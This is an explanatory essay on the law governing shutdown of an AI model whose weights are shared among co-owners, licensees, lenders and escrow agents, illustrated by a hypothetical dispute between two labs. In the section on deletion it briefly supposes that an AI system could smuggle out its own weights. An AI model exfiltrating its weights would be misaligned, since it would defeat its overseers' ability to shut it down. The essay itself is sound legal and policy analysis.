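# Who can order an AI model shut down when its weights are jointly owned

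## Shutting down a model and the ways its weights can be shared

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers stored in a very large file, and the code that runs them. The companies that trained the model, their shareholders, customers with a licence to run it, banks that have lent money against it, and the state can all have claims on the same file at once. These claims seldom conflict until one party wants the model shut down and another does not. Property, company, licensing, lending and bankruptcy law all affect who prevails, but courts have applied hardly any of this law to weights.

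### What weights are and what a copy costs

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good enough. The weights then stay fixed. When someone uses the model, the computer turns the request into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate an answer. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a statute on the developers of the most powerful models, similarly defines a weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps turn the model's inputs into outputs.

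The weights of a large AI model can fit on one portable drive. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

Copying Kimi K3 costs little. The price list for *Amazon S3*, a leading cloud storage service from AWS, gives examples in which storing a terabyte costs $27.14 a month and sending data from Ireland to the internet costs 9 cents a gigabyte. At those rates, Kimi K3 would cost about $42 a month to store and about $140 to send to someone else.

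Training the original model costs far more than copying it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs behind its released models. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the most expensive single runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A copy therefore costs around a millionth of what a frontier training run does, which is why developers guard the weights file so closely. Anthropic's head of security told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that "protecting that one file" took up almost half of the job.

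Running a copy costs money because a model of this size needs a rack of specialised chips, but many companies have those. When Willison wrote about the Kimi K3 release, seven providers were already selling access to the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If Moonshot had switched off its own servers, the model would have kept running elsewhere, an outcome Moonshot had chosen. Two labs that each keep a copy of a joint model are in the same position on a smaller scale, even if they never considered it.

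### Withdrawing, sealing and deleting

Since the service and the file are separate things, "shutting down" a model can mean three different acts.

A developer withdraws a model when it stops offering the model to users but keeps the weights. Commercial models usually end this way, and the developer can reverse the decision once it has the chips to run the model again. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it after users protested, as Haggstrom recounts in *On model weight preservation*. Withdrawal makes more economic sense than anything more drastic. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes keeping the weights of retired models as "low-cost", while the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with their number. A developer can also withdraw a model partially, by cutting off the public but still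 serving approved customers or using the model internally. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

Sealing goes further than withdrawal because nobody may run the stored weights, not even the owner's staff. Whoever controls the storage can undo a seal as easily as a withdrawal, at least physically, so a seal depends on the security of the storage and on people keeping their promise not to run the weights.

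Deleting a model means destroying every copy that anyone can reach. Nobody can undo this without training a new model. Deletion is also the only one of the three that fails completely if a single backup is overlooked, since each backup contains the whole model.

Deleting every copy of a model's weights delays the return of its capabilities, perhaps for a long time, but people can still train a similar model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights are a discrete digital object, whereas the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They report that the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend held, training a similar model two years later would take about an eighth of the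 computing. The people who trained the first model would also skip most of the exploration, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the spending.

Haggstrom thinks there can be reason to delete a model even when sealing is available. Suppose a developer finds, some months after release, that its model is extremely dangerous, for instance because it is capable of building biological weapons. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. A reader of the essay replied that the developer could hold them offline in a secure facility, let safety researchers study what went wrong, and set a date for permanent deletion. Unlike deletion, sealing leaves the other option open, but the weights must stay secure in the meantime. The choice depends on how likely theft is and how much anyone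 would learn from the weights, and two reasonable owners could disagree about both.

Existing definitions tend to combine these acts or divide them differently. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists four kinds of shutdown: removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning it (which includes destroying data), and imposing a moratorium on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it. The first two are withdrawal in the sense used here, though cutting power to every machine running the model also ends internal use. The moratorium is close to sealing.

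The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as the "cessation of operation" of the model, its training and its derivatives, so a developer could have complied without deleting anything. The definition covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". On a natural reading, a lab would not have needed the ability to stop a copy held by its partner. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, does not include shutdown in its definitions, and analysts for the California State Assembly described it as a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

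### Stopping, blocking and compelling

Asking who "controls" a model hides three separate powers.

One is the power to stop the model, meaning to withdraw, seal or delete it on one's own authority. A party may have this power over its own copy but no say over anyone else's, a limit that guidance on AI risk mostly doesn't address. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) follows the US standards agency in asking that an organisation assign clear responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a misbehaving system. That works when one organisation has the only copy. O'Brien and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem. They concede that their toolkit is largely unenforceable for models whose weights are public, advise developers to take care where partners have access to the weights, and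 want contracts with users to include the right to shut down.

Another power is the power to block someone else from stopping the model. A party might have it because the other side needs its consent, or because a judge orders everyone to leave the file alone. Blocking a deletion preserves the file, but the file may sit unused for years, because the other side only has to refrain from deleting it.

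The power to compel is the power to demand that the model run. This is a far greater demand, since somebody has to keep supplying chips, electricity and staff. Customers have the most reason to want this power. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications that others have built on a model, and that in some industries this may cause loss of life or serious economic harm. Customers may also be unable to go back to their old way of working. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations which come to rely on an AI system lose skilled staff and confidence in their own judgment, and do not recover them when the system goes. Still, American and English courts are generally reluctant to order an unwilling company to carry on a business, and prefer to award money. A party with a strong claim to prevent a model's deletion may therefore have little chance of forcing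 anyone to run it.

### Four ways to share a model

Who has which power depends on how the parties share the model, and they can do so in four ways.

Two parties can co-own the weights themselves. Each then has an undivided share, which is an interest in the whole file. A 60% share does not give its holder 60% of the numbers, which would be useless on their own, and it does not by itself let the holder outvote the other owner.

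The parties can instead own shares in a company that owns the weights. No shareholder then owns any part of the file. The company's directors ordinarily decide what happens to the weights, so a dispute over shutdown becomes a dispute about board seats, votes and directors' duties. This arrangement and direct co-ownership of the weights may look alike in a press release about a 60–40 joint venture, but a different body of law governs each.

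A party can also hold a right in weights that belong to someone else. A licensee may use the weights on agreed terms, with or without a copy of its own. A lender may have a security interest, which lets it take and sell the weights if the borrower defaults. Both stand to lose if the owner deletes them.

The last way to share weights is to share possession of them. Several people may each hold a copy, or each may hold part of the key to a single encrypted copy. The people who possess the weights can easily be different from those who own them. An owner may have no access to a copy, while an escrow agent, who stores material and releases it when agreed events occur, has a complete copy but no right to use it.

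A model is easier to shut down when its holders split an encryption key than when each has a full copy of the weights. If three holders each have a full copy, any one of them who is willing and has enough chips can run the model, and all three must act to delete it. If there is instead a single encrypted copy and all three pieces of a split key are needed to open it, any holder can keep the model off by refusing to use their piece, or effectively delete it by destroying that piece. Holders can no longer count on this power once they open the file together, because anyone who can then read it can make an unencrypted copy.

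### The case of Labs A and B

A hypothetical dispute involves most of these relations. Labs A and B trained a model together and co-own its weights, with A holding 60% and B 40%. The other parties became involved through ordinary business deals.

| Party | Interest in the model | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60% co-owner | Yes |
| Lab B | 40% co-owner | Yes |
| Lender L | Has lent A $300 million against A's assets | No |
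| Licensee C | May run the model until 2032 | Depends on the licence |
| Escrow agent | Keeps a deposit for release on agreed events | Yes, the third |

A then discovers that the model has a dangerous capability. It wants every copy deleted. B refuses.

If C runs the model on its own machines, shutting it down also means finding and deleting a fourth copy. If C uses the model through a lab's servers, it has no copy to delete and loses access as soon as the lab withdraws the model.

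A's reasoning is essentially Haggstrom's, that someone could steal the weights as long as the file exists. B can reasonably reply that a dangerous model is worth studying and that B put money into it. B might accept withdrawing the model, or even sealing the weights, and object only to deleting them, because deletion is irreversible.

If A deletes only its own copy, the danger hardly changes, because B and the escrow agent still have theirs. A can no longer run or study the model, and L may complain that A has damaged the collateral for the loan. To shut the model down, A needs power over the other copies too. Even if every copy were deleted, B's engineers would remember how they trained the model.

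L's loan also raises the possibility of bankruptcy. In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts can ask a federal court for protection, either to reorganise under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code or to close down and sell what it has under Chapter 7. If A files, everything it owns, including its share of the weights, becomes the estate, which a trustee holds for the creditors under the court's supervision. In Chapter 11, the company's existing management usually takes the trustee's role and is called the debtor in possession. The filing halts most attempts by creditors to collect on their own. Whoever runs the estate must preserve it and get value from it, and deleting what may be its most valuable asset does neither, so managers who could have deleted A's copy before the filing might need a judge's permission afterwards. The trustee or management can ask the court to approve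 a free-and-clear sale, in which the buyer takes property without most earlier claims on it. They can also ask it to approve the rejection of a contract, which means that the company stops performing the contract and the other side has a claim for breach.

All the parties in the case are American, so US law governs it. State law covers most questions of property, contract and company control, while federal law covers bankruptcy, copyright and patents. English, EU or other law matters where it would give a different answer. These legal systems all developed their rules for land, ships, patents and software, and it is unsettled whether weights are property and, if so, what kind. Some answers about A and B are therefore arguments by analogy that a judge could reject, while others follow from rules that any court would apply.

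## What the law takes model weights to be

Labs A and B call themselves co-owners, but this has little force if the law does not recognise the weights as property. A contract binds only its parties, whereas a property right binds everyone, including a stranger who finds a copy of the file. Legislatures did not create the existing kinds of property with model weights in mind. Copyright usually protects software, but in the United States it probably does not cover weights.

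### Copyright

US copyright protects original works by human authors. The statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", whatever form it takes. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that most weights are not original works by human authors and also fall under this exclusion.

Henderson and Lemley's first premise is that no human writes the weights. In 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office required that a human have "actually formed" the expressive parts of a work, and it compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley put a training team in the same position as the client, or a weaker one, because the team picks the data and the method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers that no person chose.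 They accept that researchers can edit some of a model's behaviours directly, but the model learns most of them without such editing.

Courts have since upheld the rule that an author must be human. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused in 2025 to allow copyright in a picture because the applicant had named a machine as its only author. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling leaves A and B some room to claim copyright in the weights, because they would name their own engineers as authors.

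The best reply to the first premise is that an author need not control every detail. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on European law, raises the possibility that high-level control of training is enough, but calls the causal link debatable because the results are often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. American law offers some support. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted that a portrait photographer was an author because he had posed and lit the sitter, even though a camera made the image.

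A photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, but a lab's choices shape a model's behaviour far more than they determine the particular numbers that someone copying the weights would take. If a lab repeats a training run with the same data and method but a different random starting point, it can get a model that behaves much the same even though almost every number in the file is different.

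Henderson and Lemley's second premise is that weights are functional. They only turn inputs into outputs, and courts refuse copyright in the purely functional parts of software. One objection is that those cases mostly involved rivals who copied an interface and rewrote the rest of the program, whereas someone who takes weights copies the whole file. Another is that courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, even though people cannot readily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of source code that programmers wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This answer relies on their first premise, so a judge who accepted the training team as authors would have less reason to distinguish weights from object code.

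They also reject the argument that AI companies can claim ownership of the weights as a compilation of the training data, because the companies generally do not own that data. Their overall case is strong, but US courts do not appear to have tested it.

European law presents similar obstacles. The Wolters Kluwer post treats function as the hardest, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original, and a weight can be expressed only as a particular number. English law may favor developers more. A 1988 statute treats whoever makes "the arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, and A and B plainly made those arrangements. But the work must still be original, and judges now look for the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to find in something a computer generated. The British government has consulted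 on repealing the 1988 rule.

A and B do have copyright in the code that their staff wrote to run the model. That copyright gives the weights little protection, because anyone can run them with different code that implements the same architecture.

### Patents and the EU database right

A patent lasts about 20 years and applies even to someone who invents the same thing independently. In *Digitech* (2014), the US appeals court for patents held that a collection of data without physical form cannot be patented. That seems to rule out a patent on the weights as numbers. A lab can patent a new training method or model design, but the same court held in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent.

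In *Emotional Perception* (2024), the English Court of Appeal held that the weights of a neural network are a computer program, which cannot be patented "as such". In 2026 the UK Supreme Court relaxed the test for patenting inventions that involve programs, but still treated a neural network as a program. Neither ruling gives the weights copyright, which depends on how the work was made.

To get a patent, a lab must publish how the invention works, so a lab that relies on secrecy has reason not to apply. But a patent remains enforceable after a leak. If running the leaked weights involved a method that A and B had patented, they could sue anyone who ran the weights.

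The EU also gives a separate right to whoever invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The right lasts 15 years and stops others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. The items in the database must be independent of one another, methodically arranged and individually accessible. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights qualify. The Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and has told judges to consider what the items are worth to anyone interested in them. A simple search can find any individual number in a weights file.

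Both halves of this argument look doubtful. A single weight means nothing outside its model, whereas the height of a hill is still useful to someone who has copied it from the map. The Court has also held, in a dispute over horse-racing lists, that only money spent collecting existing data counts towards the investment, not money spent creating data, and training creates the weights. According to the post, training organises information already present in the training data, but that is a very broad reading of "collecting". A and B could not use the right anyway, because the EU reserves it for people and companies based there.

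### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits weights much better than copyright does, because it can protect information that has no author and is purely functional. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, business or technical information qualifies if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out. Nearly every state has a similar statute, and EU and UK law apply much the same test.

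A closed frontier model should easily qualify as a trade secret. Secrecy gives the weights value because a competitor with the file could skip the cost of training. Labs protect them with encryption, limits on staff access and confidentiality agreements. How much protection is reasonable depends on the value of the secret and the risk of theft, and a lab that let contractors download an unencrypted copy could lose its trade secret rights. When labs A and B hold the same weights, the secret is only as safe as the more careless lab keeps it, so A would want evidence that it had required proper security from B.

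Trade secret law protects the file containing a model's weights better than it protects what the model can do. Once a model is offered to the public, outsiders can imitate it without seeing its weights. Henderson and Lemley point to research in which people queried a model and used its answers to build a similar one. Trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering, though a provider's terms may forbid it, and at least one federal appeals court has held that mass automated copying from a public website can be improper.

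Trade secret law also gives an owner little help in a dispute about shutdown. It prohibits improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and deleting a file is none of these. B could not rely on it to stop A from erasing A's own copy. A could rely on it to stop B from running a lawfully held copy only if their contract restricted B's use.

### Owning a digital file

The remaining possibility is that the file itself is property, like a painting. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things a person can possess, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as debts. A digital file does not fit well into either category.

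The Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to maintain its database of subscribers. When the two disagreed over fees, Your Response refused to hand over the data until Datateam paid, as a garage may keep a car until the customer pays for the repairs. The court held that Your Response had no such right, because nobody can possess electronic data, and controlling access to the database did not amount to possessing it. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw a strong case for a third category of property, but thought precedent prevented the court from creating one.

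Parliament took up the idea in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, mainly to help owners of crypto-tokens. Under the Act, a thing may be property even if it fits neither traditional category, and judges decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the reform, looked for things that only one person can use at a time. A bitcoin meets that test because someone who transfers it no longer has it, but weights do not, since A and B can both run the model at once. For the same reason, the Commission provisionally concluded in 2022 that ordinary digital files fall outside the new category.

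Some American courts have been more willing to treat digital assets as property in claims for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying another person's property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a fraudster used a forged letter to persuade a registrar to transfer the domain name sex.com. The federal appeals court for the western states, applying California law, let the original holder sue the registrar. It reasoned that a domain name was property because it was a precisely defined interest that one person could control exclusively and legitimately claim. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company ended an agent's contract and took back the leased computers that held his customer records and personal emails. New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion of electronic records that were indistinguishable from printed documents, but expressly left other kinds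 of digital information undecided.

Weights are harder to fit into these rulings than the agent's emails were. They are a precisely defined file, but two labs that each hold a copy do not have exclusive control, and people don't print weights out as they do emails. Conversion also usually requires that the owner lose the use of the property, so the claim suits deletion better than copying, which leaves the original in place. If A erased B's only copy, B would have a plausible claim in New York or California, but if A erased its own copy, B would have lost nothing it was using. A state's trade secret statute may also displace the claim if the complaint is really about stolen information, as a California appeals court held in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010).

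The machines that hold the weights are property in every legal system, and computer-crime statutes forbid breaking into them. So A's 60% share does not entitle it to log in to B's servers and delete the file.

### Outsiders whose work the model has memorised

Models can memorise parts of their training data. If the law treats a memorised song as a copy stored in the weights, the song's copyright owner can object to the weights themselves as well as to the model's output.

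In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was a reproduction, as was delivering them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, and the case is now before a higher court. A critic in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* reads the judgment narrowly, as a ruling on memorisation and output, and sees the legal risk in output that comes too close to a protected work.

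GEMA won again in July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that GEMA had prompted Suno's model with each song's lyrics, title and style, using between four and 176 prompts per work. Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns, but the court found that two versions of the model reproducibly contained the songs. It ordered Suno to stop storing six works in the model "as parameters or other data structures", in the words of PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno must also stop offering in Germany the model trained on them. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the judgment is open to appeal.

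An order like this lets an outsider with no share in the weights stop the model in one country. The developer may also find it hard to comply without stopping the model. An engineer cannot delete six songs like files, because the weights that reproduce them also affect the model's other outputs. If Suno cannot remove the songs from the model, it will have to train a new one or withdraw the old one from Germany. Whether a court can also order a developer to destroy weights is a separate question about remedies.

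A week before GEMA's first victory, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, Tobitt (2025) reports. It still argued that the weights were an infringing copy that Stability had imported and distributed. The judge accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" for this purpose, but held that an article must contain a copy to infringe, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy.

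Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that model weights can be an infringing copy even if nobody copied a photograph into them. The Court of Appeal hearing is in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty might change little for models that people use online. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them and the web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep offering the web version.

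The German and English rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA showed that simple prompts could make the model reproduce its songs, whereas the London judge found no stored copies. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to draw a similar line and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The same weights could then contain a copy of one song but not another. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits they discuss, though he and Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy.

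The EU's highest court may leave the question open for now. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended in November 2026 that they decline to answer the questions about training. One reason was that there was no evidence Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Szpunar still addressed training provisionally and concluded that it involves reproducing protected works (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

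Outsiders can also sue over copying during training, regardless of what ends up in the weights. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a US appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win against a former legal-research rival over AI training in September 2026.

### What A and B have to share

A and B's 60–40 split is thus mainly a division of rights in a secret, and they have to define most of those rights by contract. The contract can specify who may run the model, who receives the revenue and who must agree before anyone deletes a copy. If it does not, a court would have to borrow default rules from another kind of co-owned property. Having a copy matters as much as having a large share, because a 60% owner without the file could not run the model.

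Henderson and Lemley warn that some US courts will not enforce even a contractual promise not to copy material that copyright does not protect, on the ground that federal copyright law overrides the promise. A and B can reduce this risk by promising to keep the weights confidential, since courts routinely enforce such promises.

Publication is a greater threat. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property, but added that an owner loses that property by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. If B posts the weights online in breach of its contract, A can sue B for damages and may also have a claim against people who download the file early on, knowing that B had no right to release it. Once the weights are widely available, however, later users have promised A nothing and are no longer taking a secret. In 2004, a California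 appeals court reversed an order against publishing DVD-decryption code, partly because the code had already spread widely online.

In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies, then gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. If they are right about copyright, Meta may have had no copyright in the weights to enforce. At least in Germany, a songwriter whose work a leaked model has memorised could be better placed than the lab that trained it to get copies taken down, because the songwriter has a copyright that can be enforced against anyone who hosts the file.

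## What one co-owner may do without the others

If labs A and B began their project without agreeing who could shut the model down, a court would have to settle their dispute with default rules, which apply when co-owners have not agreed on the matter. The choice of rule would depend on what kind of property the judge took the weights to be. Most of these rules cover who may use a shared asset and who gets the money from it. Courts have less often decided whether one owner may destroy the asset, and those cases have mostly involved physical things.

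### Patents and copyright in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Joint owners* provision, each co-owner of a US patent may make, use or sell the invention without the others' consent and without paying them a share, unless the co-owners have agreed otherwise.

An owner may also license the patent to anyone it likes. In *Schering Corporation v. Roussel-UCLAF SA* (1997), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, two drug companies co-owned a patent on a prostate cancer treatment. Schering sued a competitor, Zeneca, which was about to sell a drug for that treatment. About two weeks later, Roussel gave Zeneca a licence. The court upheld the licence, so Schering could no longer get an order stopping Zeneca or claim damages for later sales. Schering could still claim damages for any infringement before the licence, because one owner cannot waive the other's claim.

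If A and B jointly owned a patent on a method that the model uses, A, like Schering, could not stop B from running the model or licensing others to run it.

A would also need B's help to sue outsiders. In the Federal Circuit's *STC.UNM v. Intel Corporation* (2014), the University of New Mexico's licensing arm co-owned a patent with Sandia, which ran a government laboratory, and sued Intel for infringing it. Sandia wanted to stay neutral and refused to join the lawsuit, so the case could not go ahead. The court accepted that this leaves each co-owner "at the mercy" of the others. One judge dissented, arguing that the ordinary rules of procedure let a court bring in an unwilling owner. Under the majority's rule, if a thief ran the model, B could block A's lawsuit by refusing to join it.

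Co-owners of a US copyright have much the same freedom to use the work and grant non-exclusive licences, but they generally have to share the profits. In *Corbello v. Valli* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard a dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys*. A ghostwriter had written the autobiography of Tommy DeVito, a member of the Four Seasons, and the two men had agreed to split the proceeds. After the ghostwriter died, DeVito granted two former bandmates the right to use his biography in a musical. The court held that DeVito could transfer his own interest without asking the ghostwriter's widow, who had inherited the other share. She could still claim part of the profits.

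An exclusive licence, by contrast, needs every owner's agreement because it shuts out the other owners. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, confirmed this rule in *Davis v. Blige* (2007). It also refused to let a songwriter's alleged co-author wipe out her claim for past infringement by backdating a transfer. Each copyright owner can sue an infringer alone, so A is in a better position against a thief under copyright law than under patent law.

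Lazerow (2024), in *Copyright Co-Owners*, finds that a co-owner must share what a third party pays for a licence, but that courts disagree about sharing profits from a co-owner's own use of the work. B might therefore owe A 60% of what C pays for access, but much less, or nothing, for using the model in B's own products.

A co-owner's moral objection carries no more weight than a commercial one. The will of Adam Yauch, a member of the Beastie Boys, barred the use of his music in advertising. But he had written the songs with two bandmates, and DWW's *Beastie Boys’ Adam Yauch and uncertainty of joint ownership of copyright* explains that US law presumes any co-owner can license a work without the others' consent. Under that presumption, one co-owner's fear of what a model can do would not stop another from licensing it, unless the other had promised to respect that objection.

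A's 60% share doesn't help either. Under both US rules, a co-owner with a 1% share can use the whole patent or copyright, and the size of a share affects only the money.

### Countries that require consent

In English patent law, section 36 of the Patents Act 1977 lets each co-owner work the invention for its own benefit without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds. A co-owner needs the others' consent to license the patent or to assign or mortgage a share of it. Under this rule, B could run the model but could not license it to C without the other owners' consent.

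It can be hard to tell an owner's own use from a licence. According to official commentary on the section, the judge in *Henry Brothers v Ministry of Defence* (1997) held that an owner may work an invention through others. If the owner hires an independent contractor, a court must decide whether the arrangement is in substance the owner's own use or a licence. B could probably rent a cloud provider's chips to run the model for itself. If the provider sold access to its own customers and paid B a royalty, that would look much more like a licence.

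A's veto over licences also has limits. In *Hughes v Paxman* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the comptroller, the official in charge of the patent office, can order licences when co-owners are deadlocked. The order has to be rational, fair and proportionate, and should aim at a fair commercial solution. The comptroller later found no deadlock in that case and made no order. This power helps B and C more than A, since licences allow an invention to be used.

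Under English copyright law, anyone who needs the copyright owner's licence needs it from all the joint owners (*Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 173*). Tozers' *Joint ownership of copyright and the Ed Sheeran case* explains that co-owners can therefore exploit the work only together unless they agree otherwise. Running a model involves copying its weights into the chips' memory, so if English copyright covered the weights, each co-owner would need the other's permission to run the model. Either could effectively stop the other from running its copy by refusing permission.

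French law also requires joint authors to act by agreement, but if they cannot agree, a civil court decides. The court could let B go ahead despite A's objection, or side with A. Lazerow says it is unclear whether English courts can overrule a co-owner who refuses consent to a licence.

Germany is one of the few places where A's larger share might count. Its Civil Code lets co-owners decide by majority how to manage a jointly held thing or right, with votes weighted by share. A could pass a resolution on who may run the model and under what safeguards. But the same provision does not let a majority fundamentally change the shared object, or take away a minority owner's proportionate use without that owner's consent. A could therefore hardly delete the weights, and would also find it difficult to seal them against B's wishes.

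### Secrets that two labs share

A and B's strongest right in the weights is probably a trade secret, but the law on co-owners is least developed for trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to a trade secret "of another", and B can argue that the secret is its own. A would still need a promise from B, or some other duty of confidence, to stop B from running its copy.

Some courts let a company sue over a trade secret that it lawfully holds but does not own. In *Advanced Fluid Systems v. Huber* (2020), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law allowed a contractor to sue a former employee over designs that belonged to the contractor's customer. By that reasoning, either lab could sue someone who stole the weights, even if the other lab did not join the suit. The decision does not settle what two lawful holders owe each other.

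The answer changes if A and B are partners. In most American states, two companies that carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. Partners owe each other duties of loyalty and care. Unless they agree otherwise, they have equal votes whatever their shares, and all of them must agree to any decision outside the ordinary course of business. If the labs sold access to the model together and split the profits, A could argue that the weights belonged to a partnership and that B could not keep running them for itself. B could use the same argument to oppose deleting them. Companies often state in their contracts that they are not partners, but courts also look at what the companies did.

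### Destroying or dividing a shared thing

A co-owner's freedom to act alone with a physical thing does not extend to destroying it. Under section 10 of the English *Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977*, someone who destroys shared goods without the other owner's authority, or does anything "equivalent to the destruction of the other's interest", cannot use co-ownership as a defence. If A burned a painting that it owned with B, B could sue.

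This section probably does not cover a weights file. The Act's definition of goods excludes money and "things in action", such as debts, and after the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Your Response* it is hard to call a file goods. A drive is goods, so if the labs had bought one together and kept the only copy of the weights on it, A could not lawfully smash it.

The New York Supreme Court recognized the same principle in *Herbert v. Fields* (1915). The composer Victor Herbert tried to stop a silent film of a comic opera for which he had written the music, arguing that showing it to large crowds at low prices would destroy the work. The judge thought nobody would dispute that a co-owner may not destroy the article owned, but limited the rule to physical destruction and refused to apply it to a fall in value. Deleting a file is much closer to physical destruction than to reducing a work's value.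 New York's highest court has also allowed a claim for the taking of electronic records, so B would have a respectable argument if A deleted the last copy.

A rule against destroying shared property would apply to co-owner A only if A deleted the weights from co-owner B's servers or deleted the last copy. If A deletes only its own copy and another remains, the shared weights still exist.

Under a related doctrine called waste, an owner whose use of shared land badly reduces its value, for instance by felling the timber to sell, must compensate the others for their share of the loss. Several courts have suggested that a copyright owner may not license a work in a way that destroys it, but Lazerow could find no case decided on that ground.

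Patry (2007), in *A Blazing Waste?*, argues that the doctrine of waste has no place in copyright, because a judge who can see that farmland is exhausted still cannot tell vigorous exploitation of a work from over-exploitation. He adds that a state court applying the doctrine would obstruct a right granted by federal law. A reader replied with the case of a co-owner who converts to "free culture" and licenses the work to everyone for nothing, so that the other owner's share is zero. The reader later conceded that a state court could not order the co-owner to stop, but maintained that it could award damages.

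The reader's example is close to what would happen if B published the weights. Patry's objection about federal law is also much weaker if the weights have no copyright, since B would then have no federal copyright to exercise. But Patry replied by asking whether an author who refuses a film deal is also committing waste. If a court treated the weights like farmland, B could likewise claim that A was wasting a valuable asset by refusing to let anyone run it.

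The dispute between A and B most closely resembles one between co-owners of a ship, which earns nothing while idle but can be lost on a voyage. In *Steamboat Orleans v. Phoebus* (1837), the US Supreme Court described the traditional rule. The majority owners may choose the voyage, but a minority that objects can make them give security for the ship's safe return. If the majority will not use the ship at all, the minority may send it out after giving the same kind of security. A does not want the model to run, but under this rule B could run it after giving A security. That security would protect A's investment but not the people the model might harm.

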